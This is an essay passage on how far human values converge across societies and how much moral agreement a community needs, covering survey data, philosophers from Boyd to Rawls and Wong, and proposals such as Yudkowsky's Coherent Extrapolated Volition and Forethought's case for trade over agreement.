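The shares of people in India, Kenya and Nigeria who call divorce wrong were within 8 points of one another in 2013 and differed by as much as 35 points in 2025. Kenya and Nigeria both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 2 points to 25. Kenya is now closer to the United States, where 23 per cent call divorce wrong, than to Nigeria. India became less tolerant, largely because Indian women became more critical of divorce. Kenya therefore moved closer to some countries and further from others, which a worldwide average would not show.

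### Crying on the bus

Surveys ask about divorce and homosexuality because people disagree about them, so the answers may overstate how much values differ. Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary conduct instead in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and eating, would be in 10 situations, such as a library, a funeral or a job interview.

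Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, and people agreed closely about what was wrong with each act. Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, based on how much weight each society gave to care and liberty compared with loyalty, authority and purity. How often people saw an act as vulgar correlated .96 between the two halves, and how often they saw it as inconsiderate correlated .92. But the more individualistic societies were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. People therefore seem to largely agree on what an act is like but differ over how much each fault matters, which looks more like a disagreement about ends than about facts.

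For 12 of the behaviours, the researchers could compare their results with ratings from 2000–2003 in 22 societies. The changes were small and consistent. On a six-point scale, the acceptability rating for crying rose by 0.56 points on average, and it rose in every society. Ratings rose by 0.48 points for listening to headphones and 0.28 for eating. They fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing, with declines in more than four fifths of the societies.

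Eriksson and colleagues had used modernisation theory to predict these changes, with partial success. As predicted, norms became slightly more permissive overall, by 0.03 points, and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The theory also implied that people would become more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, but they became stricter. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, though they proposed this only after seeing the result.

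The comparison covers only two dates, and its samples were people the researchers could easily reach, many of them students. It also measures the direction of change but not the differences between societies, which may be as large as before even if all of them have become more tolerant of behavior such as crying on the bus.

### A lag or a lasting difference

Modernisation theorists can accept all the evidence of divergence and say that some countries are simply behind. Suppose approval of divorce in one country rises by 0.1 a decade, from 0.3 in 1980 until it levels off at 0.8. A second country begins the same climb thirty years later. It may reach 0.8 too, closing the gap, or stop at 0.5.

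| Year | First country | Second country, if it is behind | Second country, if it stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2010 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2040 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2060 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The gap is the same under both possibilities for fifty years. It widens until 2010 and then stays at 0.3 for two decades, so the recent slowing of divergence in the World Values Survey doesn't favour either possibility.

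Comparing countries at the same level of income is more informative than comparing them in the same year. Canada and Hong Kong both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020, yet their views on homosexuality were further apart in 2020 than in 2000. Richer European countries have more distinctive values, but there is no clear link in Asia or Africa. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a country's values depend on its present income. Reversals are also hard to reconcile with it. If a country were merely behind, its values should stay the same or move slowly in the same direction as those of the countries ahead, but Indians have become more opposed to divorce and Pakistanis keener on obedience. Either change could be temporary.

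Another version of this view allows for a delay, because people form their values when they are young and a country's average changes only as older generations die. On this view, Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough to become less religious. Researchers could test this by comparing people who grew up equally rich in different countries, whatever year they were born. If the difference is only a lag, young people in Hong Kong should have values similar to those of Canadians who had equally prosperous childhoods, and each new generation should bring the two countries' averages closer. If people born into wealth in Hong Kong remain far from those Canadians in their values, and their children do too, more time won't close the gap.

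## How much agreement a moral community needs

Values have converged on some questions and diverged on others, so a moral community that required everyone to want the same things would have few members. But people can share a standard for settling claims without sharing every end. Philosophers disagree about how much people must share to form a moral community.

Smith originally gave the most demanding answer, requiring complete agreement in idealised desires. He thought that without it nobody would have a reason to do anything. If we apply this test case by case, rational agents might have a shared reason not to torture anyone but none that settles how much to give a friend. If we apply it to morality as a whole, a single lasting disagreement among such agents would leave everyone without reasons. That seems far too strict, because people who will never agree about what they owe friends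 and strangers still settle disputes about theft every day.

### Whether people who disagree mean the same thing

A weaker requirement is that people mean the same thing by "right" and "wrong". If they don't, they may not be arguing about the same question.

Richard Boyd holds that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. "Water" referred to H2O long before anyone knew chemistry, because people were responding to H2O when they used the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people could likewise make serious mistakes about goodness and still be talking about it.

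In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons began a series of papers against Boyd's theory. They imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. Suppose our use of the word responds to whether an act maximises happiness, while theirs responds to whether it obeys certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the word then refers to different properties on the two planets. If we call a useful lie right and they call it wrong, both statements could be true, and we would not be disagreeing.

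Most people find it hard to believe that two peoples who apply "right" differently mean different things by it. If the liquid in another planet's rivers were a different chemical, XYZ, we would conclude that its inhabitants meant something else by "water". *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) points out that we don't react this way to "right", since the two peoples seem to be giving different answers to the same moral question. Our reaction depends on the role the word plays. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, describe people who are obviously talking about fitness, because they call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise and say that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss.

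Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd's kind of theory by arguing that what "right" refers to depends on the theory people would hold after correcting the flaws in their thinking. If people on Earth and Twin Earth would arrive at the same theory, they already mean the same thing by "right". Merli suspects that few moral theories are stable end points, because views that combine duties with concern for results tend to be hard to sustain under scrutiny. Someone who accepts any reason to promote good results may find it hard to stop short of consequentialism.

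If people on the two planets would still end up with different moral theories, Merli thinks we should distrust our feeling that they disagree. Our improved selves would have considered the other planet's theory and rejected it, and they would deny that the people there mean what we mean by "right". Since our improved selves understand morality better than we do, we should defer to them.

The first part of this defence relies on convergence, so it has the same problems as Smith's argument. *Moral Twin Earth* objects that removing errors and inconsistencies may not be enough to produce convergence, and that a stricter ideal would assume which morality is correct. Boyd himself tried to explain shared reference without ideal convergence, but *Normative realism* argues that this is harder than many realists have supposed.

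Elliott and Isserow avoid the problem by holding that real disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and doesn't require shared meaning. That seems right for practical purposes. If one side is trying to permit an act and the other is trying to stop it, they are still in conflict even if each means something different by "right".

Shared meaning would not settle it either. In another of their examples, Sonya thinks that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano disagrees, although they seem to agree on all the relevant facts. Even if they mean the same thing by "wrong", they may have no common way to find out who is right. So a moral community needs more than a common moral vocabulary, and perhaps it doesn't need a common vocabulary at all.

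### Fair terms of cooperation

John Rawls looked for agreement on a narrower subject, the basic rules of a society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that even sensible, sincere people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life if they are free. Evidence is complicated, important concepts are vague, and people's experiences lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. He called these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgement.

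The burdens of judgement are a reason not to expect agreement in any real society. They are a weaker objection to the convergence assumption, because a person with full information and faultless reasoning would be free of some of them. But nobody in Rawls's society meets that standard, and its members need rules now.

John Rawls proposed an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, a utilitarian because persecution causes misery, and a follower of Kant because people's autonomy deserves respect. They don't share a final end, but any of them can appeal to the principle in a dispute with the others.

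Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In a truce, two churches may tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win. If one of them grows, it will have no reason to keep the peace. In an overlapping consensus, each church would go on supporting toleration after becoming the majority, because its own beliefs support it. A truce and a consensus can look identical until the balance of power changes.

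Rawls's approach belongs to a tradition called public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government coercion is legitimate on this view only if it rests on principles that all citizens could reasonably accept.

Some people reject terms that require toleration. A believer may think that saving souls matters more than freedom, and that a state which tolerates heresy helps to damn its citizens. Rawls would call him unreasonable, because a reasonable person offers others fair terms and accepts that the burdens of judgement make some disagreement inevitable. But this makes it partly true by definition that all reasonable people accept toleration. Hubin made the same complaint about theories that build concern for others into their definition of rationality.

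Rawls can answer that he was asking which rules people could live under if they were already willing to cooperate fairly, not trying to convert the believer. That question is worthwhile, and answering it requires much less agreement than Smith did. But the answer leaves the believer subject to rules whose justification he rejects. It also mostly doesn't address the dispute between Vance and the pope about what citizens owe to outsiders, because Rawls designed his principles for the citizens of one society.

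### More than one moral community

Gilbert Harman rejected the idea that everyone belongs to one moral community. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that morality comes from implicit agreements, in which people intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that others will too. He thought that when we say someone morally ought to do something, we assume that they have joined such an agreement and so have a reason to comply.

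Harman thought bargaining over moral rules explained why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a rule requiring mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong would resist it. The two sides would settle on something like a strong rule against harm and a weaker duty to help.

Under relativism, two people who belong to the same agreement can disagree about what it requires, and one of them can be mistaken. If they belong to different agreements, each may be right by his own standards. They may still want incompatible things, but they have no common standard for deciding the conflict.

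In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature limits how much they can vary. He holds that moralities exist to help people cooperate and to help individuals lead worthwhile lives. Because people are partly selfish and resent being exploited, for example, any adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good. A morality that let a few people prey on everyone else would be inadequate, but one society may give more weight to individual rights and another to relationships and community, and both may have adequate moralities.

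This fits the ethnographic evidence quite well, since societies approve of the same seven cooperative rules but seem to rank them differently. It also suggests that shared psychological needs can rule out some moralities while leaving more than one possible, which is more plausible than the idea that they give everyone identical ends.

Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023), in *The revenge of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that people may agree about human needs without sharing a single morality. Some defenders of Boyd say that we and the people of Moral Twin Earth are both talking about what satisfies human needs. Stamatiadis-Bréhier compares ways of meeting those needs to diets. People in the Americas once lived on potatoes, maize and game, while people in South-East Asia ate rice, fish and greens, and both diets could meet the same nutritional needs. Likewise, one kind of friendship might put keeping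 promises first, while another might let friends break them to relieve distress. If both satisfy the need for friendship equally well, people who know everything about human needs could still disagree about a broken promise.

Two such communities can leave each other alone until their members have to share something. A couple from different traditions may need to decide whether to spend their savings on his parents or on a charity. Wong thinks people should value accommodation, which means trying to keep good relations with those they disagree with. Accommodation may help the couple reach a decision, but it doesn't determine what they should decide.

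### People with little moral concern

Rawls, Harman and Wong all assume that most people care about cooperating for more than what they get out of it. Some people apparently don't, such as those with psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. How common it is depends on how psychologists measure it. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults in the general population are psychopathic. The figure was only 1.2 per cent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the standard instrument.

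Neither figure measures the share of people who care about nobody, because psychopathic traits come in degrees and some, such as impulsiveness, have little to do with a person's final ends. But even the lower figure would mean about 120 people in a town of 10,000 adults, so the uniformity assumption probably has exceptions.

Such people needn't be confused. Merli remarks that people who base all their decisions on their own interests have moral failings but aren't clearly incoherent. Some psychopaths might take Yudkowsky's imagined pill that would make them care about others, but one who refused wouldn't necessarily be mistaken about the facts.

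A community can still control such a person. He may keep his contracts because he wants people to go on trading with him, and obey the law to stay out of prison. He may even use the community's rules himself, for example by suing a neighbour for breaking a contract. The neighbour can then point out that the same rule applies to him, and everyone else can judge his conduct by a public standard, whether or not he cares about it.

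Whether this makes him a member depends partly on how we define sharing a standard. If it means being able to understand and apply the standard, he belongs. If it means having a reason of one's own to follow it even when nobody is looking, he may not. Harman would say that "he ought not to" is then the wrong kind of criticism, though we can call him dangerous or evil. Either way, the others can settle claims among themselves as before. A few exceptions refute the claim that everybody shares the same ends, but the people who do share them still form a community.

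Self-interest protects only those who can sue, punish or refuse to trade. A man who respects his neighbours only out of self-interest has no reason to respect infants, animals or foreigners who will never be able to hurt him.

### Acting where extrapolated wishes agree

How much people agree matters a great deal to anyone who wants to act on behalf of all humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what people would want under better conditions, then act on the wishes they would share.

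He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. The AI would extend this reasoning to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. The last condition means that it would model people interacting with one another rather than each person in isolation.

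Three things can go wrong with such an extrapolation.

| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable or random | Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict one another | Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't |
| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the person as he is now | Fred would need years of education to see why he would want it, or could not understand it at all |

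How much weight Clare gave her friends depended on whether she first nursed strangers or first needed rescuing. If nobody could predict which would happen first, she would have a large spread.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes have little spread or muddle. A firm and clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent, so coherence isn't the same as a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to bring something specific about than to prevent something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to make everyone eat it now, but a decent reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave the options open.

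Before publishing the essay, he came to doubt that the rules for weighing agreement belonged in the AI's starting instructions, because a requirement to compromise could make it too hard to replace those instructions with better ones. The first extrapolation was meant to ask humanity what system it wanted, which might not be this one.

The proposal therefore needs enough agreement to get started, and agreement on something decent, but it doesn't need everyone to have the same final ends. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become nice on reflection. The other 80 per cent would protect themselves out of ordinary selfishness, but they might also let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it.

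He had no complete answer. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thought programmers should not impose their own morality on everyone. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and approve or veto it, but not change it. A veto could prevent a disaster, but the judge would have to use somebody's values to decide what counted as one.

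Yudkowsky also imagines a man called Dennis, who thinks fairness requires that he own the world. Yudkowsky asks his critics what general advice they would give a programmer if they couldn't mention their own names. Nobody but Dennis would recommend giving the world to Dennis. This is a good argument for including everyone, and it works even on selfish people, as long as they have no better way to get the world for themselves.

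### Trading instead of agreeing

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill are more pessimistic about agreement. They think it is unlikely, even in favourable conditions, that most people with power would both come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

Some argue that present agreement is weak evidence for convergence on final ends, partly because people agree most about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. With far better technology, the first might aim for constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a disaster.

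People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only 10 metres. If two walkers' paths differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart at that point but will be almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards one destination. An optimist can reply that reflection often leads people to arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves, which suggests that they aren't wandering aimlessly, but people on diverging paths could each have that experience.

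One argument against expecting people to converge on the same final ends applies whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it may well be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it, or that people would avoid learning it. If there isn't, people's conclusions depend on how they choose to reflect, and that involves too many choices for everyone to make the same ones. Even two utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

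Superintelligent advisers would probably settle many factual disputes, but they might not correct everyone's mistakes, because people could ask them how to achieve the ends they already have, as politicians do with advisers now. Some hope that people will become more altruistic once they have all they could want for themselves, but being very rich does not seem to be enough. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn.

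Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. If most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted.

Groups that want the same resources may find a use that suits both. Suppose that one group values bliss, another values wisdom, and each controls half the resources. If they act separately, each achieves half of what it could with all of them. If they pool their resources to create people who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers this 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, both do much better. But two groups that want to worship different gods can't compromise in this way, even though their ends look more similar. How well people can trade depends on whether their ends are compatible,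 and similar ends aren't always compatible.

Threats could ruin trade between people with different values. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or not. Trade also doesn't help those with nothing to offer unless somebody else cares about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that oppressed people have often won better treatment by protesting and striking, but chickens can't do either. A majority could also ban what a minority values instead of bargaining over it.

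So trade also needs some agreement, at least on who owns what, which threats to forbid and who enforces the contracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system able to prevent destructive threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Although the parties here may be bargaining over galaxies, this is close to Rawls's problem of people who reject the terms.

Their pessimism about convergence also depends on how much convergence they require. They assume that a future must match the correct view very closely to achieve most of its potential value, so small differences in ends cause enormous losses. A moral community doesn't need that much agreement. Two utilitarians could agree that one owes the other $50 even if they would build different universes because they disagree about which brains feel the most pleasure.
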